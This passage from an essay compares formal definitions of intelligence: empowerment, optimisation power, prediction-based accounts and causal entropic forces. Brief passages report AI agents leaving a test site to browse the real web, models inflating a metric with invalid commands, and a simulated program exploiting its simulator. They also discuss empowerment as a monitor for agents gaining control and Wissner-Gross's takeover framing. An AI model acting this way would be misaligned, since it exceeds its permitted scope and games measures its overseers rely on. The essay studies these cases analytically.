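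All three tasks are about survival, in the sense that the agent has to avoid states from which it can do little or nothing. Jung and colleagues admitted that empowerment fails when the goal is arbitrary, such as a particular spot in a maze or a pendulum held at a slant, but argued that in a maze it at least leads the agent to a central place, which is a good place to start once the goal becomes known. That argument is fair when the goal is still unknown, though the AI researcher Alexander Turner later gave counterexamples to empowerment as a measure of power. But in the nine-room game the goal is already known, and it lies in the state with the least empowerment.

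### Agents that act through text

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses empowerment to test AI agents that browse websites and operate software by writing text, without anyone having to mark the results. Developers usually test such agents on tasks that people have written and can mark, which takes a lot of work and reveals little about what else an agent can do.

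Measuring empowerment requires a way to compare situations, but an agent on the web meets far too many to list, and two different sentences may describe the same one. Song and colleagues' program, EELMA, converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then learns to pick out which later observation followed a given moment, first without being given the agent's action and then with it. How much the action helps is an estimate of how much information it carried about what came next.

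The result differs from the quantity that Klyubin and colleagues defined, because it depends on what the agent actually does rather than on the most it could do. Song and colleagues call this result *effective* empowerment. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the original quantity *potential* empowerment and notes that recent work does not always distinguish the two.

Song and colleagues first tried EELMA on a small grid and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. They could also calculate effective empowerment directly in both. EELMA's estimates ranked the states in nearly the same order as the direct calculations, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09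 bits in the puzzle. Across such changes, agents with more empowerment generally did better at the tasks.

They then tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B) on WebArena, which has working copies of an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum and a site for programmers. On three of the four sites, effective empowerment correlated strongly (0.83 to 0.94) with a success score that gave more weight to quick successes. There was no such correlation in the shop, perhaps because the hard part there was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site.

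With only four models on each site, high correlations are fairly easy to get. Over all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, while simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, reached at most 0.16. A correlation of 0.39 still allows large errors about particular models. On the forum, for example, o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and GPT-4o-mini 5 of 106, yet o3's effective empowerment was slightly lower, at 0.39 bits against 0.42.

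High empowerment did not always mean good performance. Qwen did badly on the forum but had fairly high empowerment, because in 40% of its attempts it left the test site and browsed the real web. In a retail customer service test, small models scored higher on empowerment than a larger model because they invented invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. These commands affected what the models saw next but did not help with the task.

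The most promising result came from a test in which Song and colleagues hid a username and password on the shop's site and required the agent to log in before it could do any administrative work. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09, which is negative only because EELMA is an approximation. Neither step earned any reward, so a monitor could use empowerment to detect when an agent gains control of something new, whether or not empowerment measures intelligence.

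### Bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, relate empowerment to the energy an agent needs in order to exercise it. Their ratio is

η = max I(A; O) / (expected energy used), over all probability distributions p(a)

where O is what the agent observes at the end. Suppose four of the hall's eight doors are light and take one joule to open, and the other four take five. An agent that can spend only one joule on average has to keep to the light doors, which gives it 2 bits, or 2 bits per joule. One that can spend three can use all eight equally, which gives it 3 bits, or 1 bit per joule. The more capable agent has the lower ratio, and Takahashi and Hayashi accordingly recommend reporting how much empowerment each energy budget allows, instead of the ratio alone.

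The ratio also depends on which energy one counts. If each agent uses another 9 joules just by being switched on, the first gets 2 bits for 10 joules and the second gets 3 bits for 12, so the second is now more efficient. Takahashi and Hayashi advise counting all the energy by default and reporting the idle part separately.

Although the paper has "intelligence" in its title, it describes empowerment as a property of the connection between an agent's body and its environment. Empowerment is not meant to score the controller that chooses the actions.

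### The fool in the hall

A fool and a genius standing in the hall both have 3 bits of empowerment, and in the sealed room both have none. Klyubin and colleagues, who invented the measure, intended this. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they explain that measuring empowerment is like removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. They proposed empowerment as something for an agent to seek, not as a definition of intelligence. As a definition, it would wrongly count Chen's ordinary person inside a superhuman robot as more intelligent, because a stronger body gives that person more empowerment.

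An agent's empowerment depends partly on what it knows. Suppose a player can choose between two doors, one leading to a red room and the other to a blue room. The red room is on the left in half of all buildings and on the right in the rest. If the player can't tell which kind of building it is in, its choice of door gives no information about the colour it will see, so its empowerment is zero. If a sign at the entrance shows which kind it is, the player's empowerment is one bit. Klyubin and colleagues call this version *contextual* empowerment, and additional knowledge never lowers it. A player who notices and remembers more can therefore score higher, but using that knowledge badly doesn't reduce the score.

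An agent can also be wrong about its options. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. A fool who thinks that all eight doors open into the same room has 3 bits of objective empowerment and 0 bits of subjective empowerment. The difference reflects the fool's mistaken belief. But high subjective empowerment is not in itself a sign of intelligence, since a player who imagines sixteen rooms beyond the hall would have 4 bits of it.

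Song and colleagues' effective empowerment seems better suited to comparing minds, because it depends on how an agent behaves. In the hall, a fool who always pushes the nearest door scores zero, but so does a genius who always goes straight to the one room he wants, while a fool who pushes doors at random scores the full 3 bits. Over many steps the random fool scores lower, because his later moves obscure the effects of his earlier ones. Song and colleagues also give their agents many different goals, so a competent agent has to act differently from one attempt to the next.

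Even so, the random player in the hall scores as high as an agent that always finds the room it was sent to. Measuring the information between the room somebody names and the room the player reaches would separate them, because the competent player would score 3 bits and the random one zero. This measure is close to Dennett's definition of control, but a machine that reads the route off a card would also score 3 bits.

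A defender of empowerment can reply that an agent shows intelligence by finding empowered states, not just by being in them. At the start of the nine-room game, a player who tosses a coin enters the hall half the time and ends up with 1.5 bits of empowerment on average, while a player who has understood the layout goes right and ends up with 3. If all players have the same body and starting point and play in many different buildings, a consistent difference in the empowerment they reach reflects skill. The pendulum agent did something similar when it found its way from the bottom to the top.

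This reply answers the objection about position, but it turns empowerment into a goal. Players now score well for achieving that goal, as they would under Legg and Hutter's formula if the environment rewarded empowerment. A player who wants the prize and goes left makes the right choice but would score zero. The defender could limit the test to agents that don't yet know what they want, but then it would not apply to most of what people use their intelligence for.

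## Steering the future: optimisation power from 2008 to 2025

An agent that goes left for the prize ends up with no empowerment but gets the highest possible score on the measure of steering that Yudkowsky set out in two blog posts in 2008. *Optimization* (2008) uses the example of a Toyota Corolla. Almost every way of rearranging its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would produce something worse, and usually nothing like a car. Yudkowsky calls the Corolla optimised because so few arrangements are as good. It is not optimal, because its designers could have built a better car.

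*Optimisation power* expresses this rarity in bits. One ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds what share of them are at least as good as the one the agent achieved:

optimisation power = log₂ (1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

An agent that hits a one-in-a-million target has a power of about 20 bits. In the nine-room game, only one of the nine outcomes is at least as good as the prize, so reaching it scores log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Any other room scores 0, because all nine outcomes are at least as good. If the player had ranked the rooms from best to worst and reached the second best, the score would be log₂ (9/2), or 2.17 bits.

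The score depends on how rare a success is, not on how much it matters. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that will either save or destroy the world, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position takes one bit of optimisation, the same as making sure a coin lands heads. He does not treat the score alone as a measure of intelligence, and suggests dividing it by the resources used.

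### Where steering meets bounded choice

Ortega and Braun's model gives the same 3.17 bits for the nine-room game if the agent's default is to pick a room at random. The information the agent uses rises to this figure as the penalty for thinking falls to zero (β grows without limit).

The two quantities are equal whenever an agent is certain to get its best outcome and both calculations use the same default. Perfect steering is then equivalent to choosing with unlimited thought.

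The two measures differ for less reliable agents. At β = 2 the player gets the prize 48% of the time and uses 0.61 bits of information, but its optimisation power averages 1.52 bits. The difference comes from luck, because optimisation power is the full 3.17 bits whenever the player gets the prize, even by chance. A player who picks rooms at random therefore still averages 0.35 bits.

Neither quantity measures effort. Ortega and Braun note that turning over a coin, closing a door and turning a train round can each settle which of two positions something is in. Each action fixes one bit if the positions were equally likely, but the energy needed per bit differs greatly.

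### What counts as one outcome

Suppose a builder puts a partition across the prize room, and the player likes both halves equally. Two outcomes in ten are then as good as the prize, so reaching it scores only 2.32 bits. If the builder partitions one of the other rooms instead, the prize scores 3.32 bits. If the builder adds eight more rooms off the hall without partitioning any, it scores 4.09. The player pushes the left door in every case.

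*Towards Measures of Optimisation* handles partitions by replacing the count of outcomes with a default probability distribution. The share becomes the probability of doing at least as well by default, and a partition only divides one room's probability between its two halves. But someone has to choose the default, and the score depends on that choice. Reaching the prize scores 3.17 bits if the default is a random room and 1 bit if it is a random choice of doors.

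Yudkowsky wanted the default to describe what would happen if nothing were optimising, which is hard to work out. In one of his examples, a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. *Meaning and Agency*, in a passage that a reader quoted under *Optimisation Measures* (2023), points out that his real beliefs cannot serve as the default. He expects to reach the airport whichever way the friend turns at the next junction, so by that standard the friend achieves nothing. To get a useful default, he must imagine the journey with the same car and roads but without the friend's skill. He can only do this if he already knows which part of the scene is the agent, so the measure can be used to check a suspected agent but not to find one.

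People also change the default without noticing. Yudkowsky suggested we tend to compare a solution with what a person would find obvious, rather than with random noise. A program that does something easy for us but very hard for a chimpanzee then seems to have done nothing. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said AI had made no progress.

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, found cases in which an agent optimises even though the outcome would have been no worse if it hadn't. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts thought experiments from the philosophy of free will. The nine-room game would provide such a case if an attendant were ready to push the player through the left door whenever the player started towards the right one. The player wants the prize, knows where it is and walks left, so the attendant never has to act. The player would have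 got the prize whichever door they chose, so they score 0 bits against that default.

This case matters for the proposal that intelligence is control over the future because the player steered competently but did not change the outcome. One could reply that the player would have changed the outcome in a building without an attendant. That is a good reply, but it judges the player by a general ability rather than by what happened in this game.

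### Reading a goal from behaviour

Measuring optimisation power also requires knowing what the agent wants. If thirty coin flips produce an irregular sequence, anyone can say afterwards that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, and credit it with 30 bits. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment that any behaviour could be explained by some set of preferences. *Defining optimization* does not regard such trivial goals as a serious threat, but accepts that a good definition has to explain why they don't count.

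Yudkowsky answers that describing a mind's wants and abilities is worthwhile only if it shortens the whole description of what happens. Listing the results of the thirty coin tosses takes 30 bits. Saying that a mind wanted that sequence takes at least as many, because the description must still include the sequence.

Suppose instead that a player visits twenty buildings, the prize is in a different place each time, and the player always finds it. Listing the rooms the player entered takes 3.17 bits per building, or 63 bits in total. If the statement "this player always gets the prize" takes 15 bits, it shortens the message by 48 bits, because anyone who has the buildings' plans can work out the rooms from it. The statement is shorter than the list only when the player has visited at least five buildings.

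Yudkowsky added that there must be no simpler description that predicts the behaviour without mentioning goals. We can predict a coin that always lands heads without supposing that it wants to. The same is true of a player who keeps visiting the original building, because "goes left" predicts everything the player does. A goal predicts the player's behaviour better than a habit only once the prize has moved. Yudkowsky accepted that this makes the test depend on the observer, since a powerful enough mind might predict people from the workings of their brains without mentioning what they want.

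An observer can sometimes recognise optimisation without knowing its final goal. Yudkowsky imagined finding alien machinery with flexible cables that carry huge currents without resistance at high temperatures. We might not know what the electricity was for, but we could see that somebody had found an extremely good way to move it.

Rarity alone is weak evidence of an optimiser. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that if any optimiser present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that there is no optimiser, even though a result this good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The observer has to compare the probability of the result with an optimiser to its probability without one.

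*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that if an agent can make mistakes, the length of the message may not be enough to determine what it wants. A player who finds the prize in all twenty buildings may want it and choose well, or may want to avoid it and choose as badly as possible. Both descriptions predict the same doors and are about equally short, yet the player scores 3.17 bits per building on the first and zero on the second. Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson was that similar creatures often want similar things, and most keep their preferences for longer than we watch them, so we usually know something about an agent's preferences in advance. This works well for people but is less help with a new kind of machine.

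In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) base a measure on the idea that a goal must help to predict behaviour. They model agents that pursue a given goal with every level of competence and otherwise act as randomly as possible. The measure is how much better the most accurate of these models predicts the real agent's choices than chance does. In their example, a mouse sees whether cheese is to its left or right and then moves. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, one that goes to it 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that moves at random scores 0.

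If the nine-room game is a single choice among nine rooms, a player who always takes the prize scores the maximum of 3.17 bits. The measure does not solve the problem of the player who hates the prize, because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues note that such a mouse could be given a negative score. They also extend the measure to systems with unknown goals by selecting, from a chosen class of goals, the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The researcher must therefore decide which goals the system might plausibly have.

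### What no measure can do at once

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the agent's preferences, so it doesn't show whether the second-best room is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes an attempt to include utilities by measuring what share of the default expected utility, counted upwards from the worst outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the nine-room game, all of it comes from the prize, so even the prize scores 0 bits. The score also depends heavily on the worst outcome. Adding a room worth −1,000 that nobody could enter would raise the prize's score to about 3.17 bits.

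Its sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, therefore sets out what a good measure ought to do. Small changes in probabilities or utilities should change the score only slightly. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, should not affect the score, because utility scales are as arbitrary as temperature scales. The score should be zero when expected utility equals its default value, and rise whenever expected utility rises. An agent that tosses a coin between two actions should get the average of their scores. Finally, the measure should be interesting, meaning that it should offer more insight than expected utility does.

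The post proves that the only measure that meets all the other requirements is expected utility, shifted so that the default scores zero and then rescaled. This conflicts with the requirement that the measure be interesting. A clever choice of scale could still make it interesting, but the post treats the proof as fairly strong evidence that at least one requirement has to be dropped.

Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the requirements. It jumps when preferences change slightly, since the score for the prize drops from 3.17 to 2.17 bits once another room becomes exactly as good. It gives the player who picks rooms at random 0.35 bits, although that player does no better than the default. And it can fall as expected utility rises. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4, and are equally likely by default. An agent that guarantees the outcome worth 3 gets 0.58 bits. An agent that tosses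 a coin between 0 and 4 averages 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is only 2.

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, proposed giving up the requirement about averages instead. His measure is the size of the smallest change to the default that would produce an expected utility at least as high as the agent's. Any change beyond that adds nothing to the score. The formula in his post compares the two distributions in a direction that gives an infinite score if any room the default allowed is ruled out, as happens when the prize is guaranteed. The table uses the other direction, which gives the same quantity as Ortega and Braun's information cost.

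| How often the player gets the prize | Yudkowsky's measure, average bits | Smallest disturbance, bits | Expected utility above the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| One time in nine (random room) | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Always | 3.17 | 3.17 | 0.89 |

A player who gets the prize half the time and otherwise enters a random room also scores 0.67 bits on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, so three lines of work give the same result here.

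A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* disputed the requirements by comparing taking a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays more, a measure that follows expected income must rate it higher, even though the robbery may be harder to carry out. So one has to decide whether optimisation means achieving something difficult or something desirable. As a measure of intelligence, Yudkowsky's version has the worse fault, because it can reward bad gambles. Someone who chose the coin toss every day would have a higher average score but steadily fall behind someone who took the 3. Garrabrant's version avoids this, but it can score only a whole distribution of outcomes, not a single result.

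### Bottle caps, livers and trees

Filan also attacked the idea behind these measures, that a system optimises something to the extent that there is more of it than there would be without the system. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), he observed that water stays in a bottle much more reliably with the cap on than off. By that definition, the cap optimises for water in the bottle, although it is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in. Filan conceded that Yudkowsky could exclude the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than one that mentions goals.

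Filan's own liver is a harder case. It is too complicated to describe briefly in mechanical terms, and without it he would die and earn nothing. Given the rest of his body, he could hardly think of anything else it could do that would make him much richer. Judged by results alone, his liver is optimising his bank balance. Filan concluded that a good definition of optimisation should refer to what happens inside a system, so that people could recognise a dangerous program from its code without running it. In a later review of the post, he wrote that to his knowledge nobody had developed such a definition.

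Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting states, its *basin*, towards a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. This is an alternative to measuring how improbable the result was. Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess of 1 and correcting it repeatedly. If someone changes the stored guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Builders working on a house are similar, since they will rebuild a wall that somebody removes overnight. Billiard balls are not an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

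The bottle cap fails Flint's test for two reasons. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a drop that gets out does not return. A cap that could catch escaped drops and put them back could pass. Flint rejects the question of whether the liver does the optimising, which is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The optimising system is a person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, and the liver is a part that this system needs.

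This works well for the cap but less well where there is nothing to correct, as with Rosenblueth and colleagues' frog. In the nine-room game, if somebody carries the player into the hall, the player can never get back to the prize, so the basin contains only the start and the prize room. The player has barely any robustness but still has the full 3.17 bits of optimisation power. If the doors let the player return from every room, the basin would contain all eleven states, but the player would be no cleverer.

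Flint's concept also includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a tree that grows a new trunk after someone cuts it down. Flint accepts both, and treats optimising systems as a wider class than agents with goals. *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions count such simple cases, although people are usually interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. Flint's notion of *retargetability* helps to separate the ball from the player. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different place just as reliably, but no tiny change will make the ball roll somewhere else. Retargetability is close to Dennett's requirement that a controller be able to produce whichever state it wants, and is closer to intelligence than robustness is.

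### One standard for prediction, none for destinations

By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares no longer described intelligence as steering alone. Their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering because only prediction has an objective standard. That standard depends on a carefully chosen scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance that the sky will be blue, and earns points equal to the probability they gave the correct answer. An honest forecast earns 0.68 points on average, but claiming 100% earns 0.80, so this rule rewards exaggeration.

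Scoring forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened fixes this. The honest forecaster, who says 80%, now averages −0.72 bits. A claim of 90% averages −0.79, and a claim of certainty scores minus infinity one time in five. Other rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total whether the forecaster predicts the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together or one after the other. Optimisation power uses the same scale because it equals the penalty for a forecaster who ignored the agent and gave so good a result only its default probability.

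Good forecasters with the same information will tend to agree, since there is only one reality to predict, but good steerers can aim for different outcomes. Two players who know the nine-room building perfectly will make identical predictions about where each door leads, yet one will go left for the prize and the other right for the third room off the hall, and neither has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares support this division between prediction and steering with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, it implies that an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs, which can be right or wrong, and a utility function, which can be anything.

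Aesop's fox shows what happens when steering and prediction get mixed up. It can't reach some grapes and decides they were sour. If it later turns down an easy chance to get them, its failure at steering has distorted its prediction of how they taste. Either it wasted energy jumping for sour grapes, or it is now missing a good meal.

In practice, prediction and steering depend on each other. Someone who wants to predict how matter behaves may need to design an experiment, discover halfway through that it requires stronger magnets, and find some. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't expect a machine to have a separate part for each, and they doubt that anyone could build a superhuman predictor that never steers.

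The standard for prediction is incomplete because reality determines the answers but not which questions to ask. If one forecaster is better on rain and another on share prices, the logarithmic rule can rank them only after somebody decides how many questions of each kind to include. Legg and Hutter faced the same choice when they weighted environments. Still, agreeing on a set of questions is much easier than agreeing on what everyone should want. Under the division, a forecaster who changes nothing also gets credit, so the 2025 definition is broader than control over the future.

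### Is prediction enough?

If prediction has the better standard, one could drop steering and define intelligence as prediction alone. Chen traces this view to theories in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and corrects its errors. Its supporters argue that prediction explains how an agent achieves its goals, since an agent with no idea what its actions will lead to can only act at random. David Gamez, whom Chen discusses, notes that in many intelligence tests people continue a series of numbers or shapes, which is a form of prediction. Chen rates the definition highly for simplicity and ease of testing.

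Chen's main objection is that if intelligence is only prediction, two people who both predict rain are equally intelligent, even if only one takes an umbrella. A weather forecasting system would be intelligent too. Defenders can reply that agents also act to make their predictions come true, like a comedian who deliberately slips at exactly the right moment. But an agent that cared only about being right could predict that it would enter any room and then walk into it, so something else has to explain why it would choose a room with a prize.

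Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction", and calls this the Extended Predictive Hypothesis. Prediction takes two forms. *Spontaneous* prediction means working through possible actions and their consequences without an outside prompt, as when someone plans a route across a city. *Reactive* prediction means instantly recognising a familiar pattern, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck. Chen calls the ability to benefit *gainability*, which consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good the resulting states would be. Of two people who foresee a good olive harvest, Chen considers the one who reserves the olive presses early and rents them out at a profit more intelligent than the one who only uses less oil until the price falls.

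Chen's definition differs most from optimisation power in requiring that the benefit come from the prediction. In the table, all three players want the prize.

| Player | Prediction alone | Optimisation power | Chen's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows where the prize is and goes left | Good | 3.17 bits | Good at both parts |
| Knows where it is but goes right out of habit | Good | 0 bits | Predicts well, gains nothing |
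| Thinks it is off the hall, but stumbles through the left door | Poor | 3.17 bits | Predicts badly, gains only by luck |

Only Chen's definition ranks the first player above the other two based on a single game. Repeated games would also reveal the lucky player's true optimisation power, but Chen's condition explains what was wrong with that player's first game.

Some researchers who favour prediction, including Tjøstheim and Stephens, leave benefit out of their definitions. Chen thinks this is largely because benefit depends on the observer's opinion. For example, whether people call an animal intelligent for licking its wound depends on whether they think licking helps the wound heal or causes infection. Chen replies that the everyday idea of intelligence already depends on beliefs and desires, so a definition may too. This is a fair point about ordinary use, but it gives up some of the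 exactness that made prediction attractive. Chen also counts benefits to others, as when a parent works hard for the family's sake. In effect, the agent's values determine the goal, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's account of steering.

Chen judges the new definition less simple than prediction alone but better on Carnap's other three criteria. The case for exactness is the weakest, because Chen gives no rule for combining prediction and gainability into one score, so there is no way to rank an excellent forecaster who gains little against a poor one who gains a lot. Chen also concluded in January 2026 that the AI agents then in wide use were not intelligent, because they lacked spontaneous prediction or gainability. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with how well models did on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 later that year.

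Chen proposes testing people and machines in simulated worlds. For example, a laundry robot would have to decide when to hang out the washing and when to bring it in, and the test would measure how wet the clothes were at the end. But a robot with a covered yard would get dry clothes however badly it forecast the rain. To measure how much prediction helped, one would have to repeat the test in the same yard with guesses in place of forecasts, and compare how wet the clothes were each time.

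## Causal entropic forces: the 2013 equation for intelligence and its critics

Chen's laundry test requires somebody to decide beforehand that dry clothes are better than wet ones. Alex Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer tried to avoid this kind of decision in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), which proposed a rule that pushes a system towards states with a greater variety of possible futures. In their simulations, simple objects that followed the rule balanced a pole, used a tool and cooperated without being given a goal.

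### From a rubber band to a range of futures

The rule extends an idea from the physics of heat. A rubber band consists of long chain molecules. A stretched chain has few possible arrangements and a crumpled one has many, so the random jostling of heat nearly always crumples the chain, and we feel a pull. Physicists call this an entropic force and write it as

F = T ∇S

where T is the temperature and S is the entropy of the present state. The gradient, ∇S, gives the direction in which S rises fastest and how steeply it rises.

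Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced the arrangements a system can have now with the paths it might follow over the next τ seconds. Because the surroundings jostle the system at random, one starting state can lead to many paths, each with its own probability. The *causal path entropy* of a starting state x is

S_c(x, τ) = −k Σ Pr(path | x) ln Pr(path | x), added up over all paths from x

This is the usual formula for entropy, applied to whole paths instead of single outcomes. The constant k converts the result into physical units. The *causal entropic force* is then

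F = T_c ∇S_c(x, τ)

The user must choose two numbers: T_c, which sets the strength of the force, and τ, which sets how far into the future the possible paths extend. In the simulations, random kicks jostled the object. The force points in the average direction of the possible first kicks, with more weight on those that open up more diverse paths later. Unlike the pull of a rubber band, which comes from collisions happening now, this force depends on possible future paths, most of which the object will never take.

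The force vanishes in three cases. If the surroundings are the same everywhere, as for a particle in endless empty space, no direction leads to a greater variety of paths than another. If τ shrinks to zero, there are no future paths to compare. And if the system and its environment are both deterministic, each starting state has only one path, so path entropy is zero everywhere.

The deterministic case matters for a definition of intelligence because steering doesn't require randomness. In the nine-room game, randomness can come only from the player's own pushes. If a player in the hall pushes doors at random, the hall has a path entropy of 3 bits and the sealed prize room has none. A player who follows the rule therefore goes right, like a player who seeks empowerment.

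### Four simulations

In the first simulation, the force moved a particle to the centre of a two-dimensional box. Wissner-Gross and Freer explained that the centre is farthest from the walls, so random motion can carry the particle along the greatest variety of paths from there. Under ordinary diffusion, only the particle's average position drifts towards the centre, while its most likely position stays where it started.

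In the second simulation, a pole hung from a cart and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright, with small wobbles like those of a person standing still. From the upright position, the cart can swing the pole to any other angle with little energy. Spinning the pole continuously would also take it through every angle, but always in the same direction, so its rotation speed would vary less.

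The tool puzzle imitated experiments with chimpanzees and crows. A large disc represented the animal. One small disc lay in the open, and another was stuck in a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter. The force acted only on the large disc, which knocked the first small disc into the tube, where it hit the second and freed it. The large disc then pushed that disc around. Path entropy covers the movements of everything in the system, so freeing a stuck object increases it.

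For the cooperation puzzle, Wissner-Gross and Freer drew on tests in which pairs of chimpanzees, rooks or elephants pull both ends of a rope to bring in something out of reach. Two discs were in separate compartments, each with a handle. A string joined the handles and ran round a bar that carried a third disc. The researchers set the masses and the drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone or out of time, and started the two discs in uneven positions, so that one could lose the string unless they began together. The causal entropic force acted on each disc independently. The discs lined up, pushed down on both handles at once and brought the third disc within reach.

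In all four cases, interesting behaviour appeared only when two conditions were met. The push had to have more energy than the system's own motion. For the pole, this meant more than the energy needed to lift it. τ also had to exceed the system's natural timescale, such as the time the pole takes to fall through a semicircle. The first condition concerns strength more than foresight, whereas Jung and colleagues' empowerment agent had a motor too weak to lift its pendulum directly.

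### The paper's claim and its author's

Wissner-Gross and Freer called their result "a first step" towards a formal link between intelligence and entropy. They concluded that it suggested a potentially general model of adaptive behaviour. That is a wider category than intelligence, since bacteria also adapt.

Wissner-Gross claimed more in public. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) quotes him describing the work as "a grand unified theory of intelligence", in which intelligence is a process that tries to capture future histories. By November, in *A new equation for intelligence*, he was presenting F = T ∇S_τ as the equation for intelligence.

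He also argued, in Edge's *Intelligence As a Property*, that scientists should stop treating intelligence as a static property. On this view it is a process that exists only over time, and upright walking, tool use and cooperation are its side effects. This is very different from ordinary use, in which we call a mathematician intelligent even while she is asleep and capturing no futures. Legg and Hutter's measure and Block's improved behavioural definition both allow for this, because they concern what a system would do if given the chance.

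In io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross suggested that intelligence may emerge from the effort to take control of all possible futures, reversing the familiar story in which machines become intelligent and then try to take over the world. He gave the example of Go, in which the best programs of the time chose the move that preserved "the greatest fraction of possible wins".

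But a program that counts wins is steering. It prefers a position with three continuations that all win to one with a thousand that mostly lose. In the nine-room game, a program that compared the fraction of wins would choose the left door, while one that compared the number of futures would choose the right. Programmers had to tell Go programs what counts as winning, which Wissner-Gross's theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

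He also cited an early balancing test with a pogo stick, in which the program found a way of pushing up and down that could break the simulation. He compared this to an AI escaping from confinement. But whatever score a program maximises, it may find a fault in its simulator, so the incident is not evidence for this particular score.

Wissner-Gross later drew a moral conclusion, arguing in Edge's *Engines Of Freedom* that destructive behaviour would be highly unintelligent because it is hard to reverse and so reduces future freedom of action. This argument does not distinguish the actor's freedom from everyone else's. A merchant who burns a rival's ships does something irreversible but may have many more options afterwards. Wissner-Gross did suggest, for safety, designing machines to maximise humanity's freedom of action instead of their own.

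### Invented physics and chosen examples

In their New Yorker article, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis objected that the physics was made up, since real particles do not behave like the discs in the simulations, and that the paper's examples were hand-picked. They listed behaviour that the theory gets wrong, including marriage and an ape taking a grape instead of keeping its options open.

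A defender can answer that food keeps the ape alive, and a living ape has more possible futures than a dead one. That explains why apes eat, but not why an ape would choose the sweeter of two equally nourishing fruits. To explain that choice, we have to mention what the ape likes.

Ball defended the made-up physics. Physicists often ask what would happen if a system obeyed a different rule, particularly in cosmology and string theory, and the answers help them see which features of a theory matter. He also thought this rule was reasonable to try, because physicists already use quantum theory to calculate the behaviour of light by adding up all its possible paths, and others had proposed that some systems maximise the entropy they produce at each moment.

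He quoted a reply in which Davis put much of the disagreement down to their different disciplines. Davis said physicists may like a single equation that produces something like elementary intelligence, but psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and "care very little about parsimony". Davis's position fits Carnap's criteria better here, since Carnap ranked simplicity below fruitfulness.

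Ball was less impressed by a promotional video for Entropica, the name of both the simulation software and Wissner-Gross's start-up. The video said that Entropica could earn money trading stocks, and Ball asked whether it had done so or had only performed adequately in a simple simulation. In *Intelligence -- what is it?*, a subtitled version of his talk, Wissner-Gross describes the stock as simulated and "range traded", meaning that its price keeps moving between a floor and a ceiling. Buying low and selling high is bound to work with such a stock, so success there is no evidence that the program could trade in a real market.

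The complaint about hand-picked examples is stronger than the one about physics. In all four simulations, the behaviour that looks clever to us also opens up more futures, so the simulations can't show whether the theory explains cleverness or the opening up of futures. A better test would separate the two, as the nine-room game does by putting the prize behind the door that leads to fewer futures.

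### Why the force may be zero

Other critics questioned the mathematics. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, said that he had published the main relations about a decade earlier in a simpler model, and called the claim about maximising the diversity of paths only partially true. The physicist Hilbert Kappen (2018) raised a more serious objection in *Comment*, arguing that the force defined by the equation is zero in systems like the four simulations.

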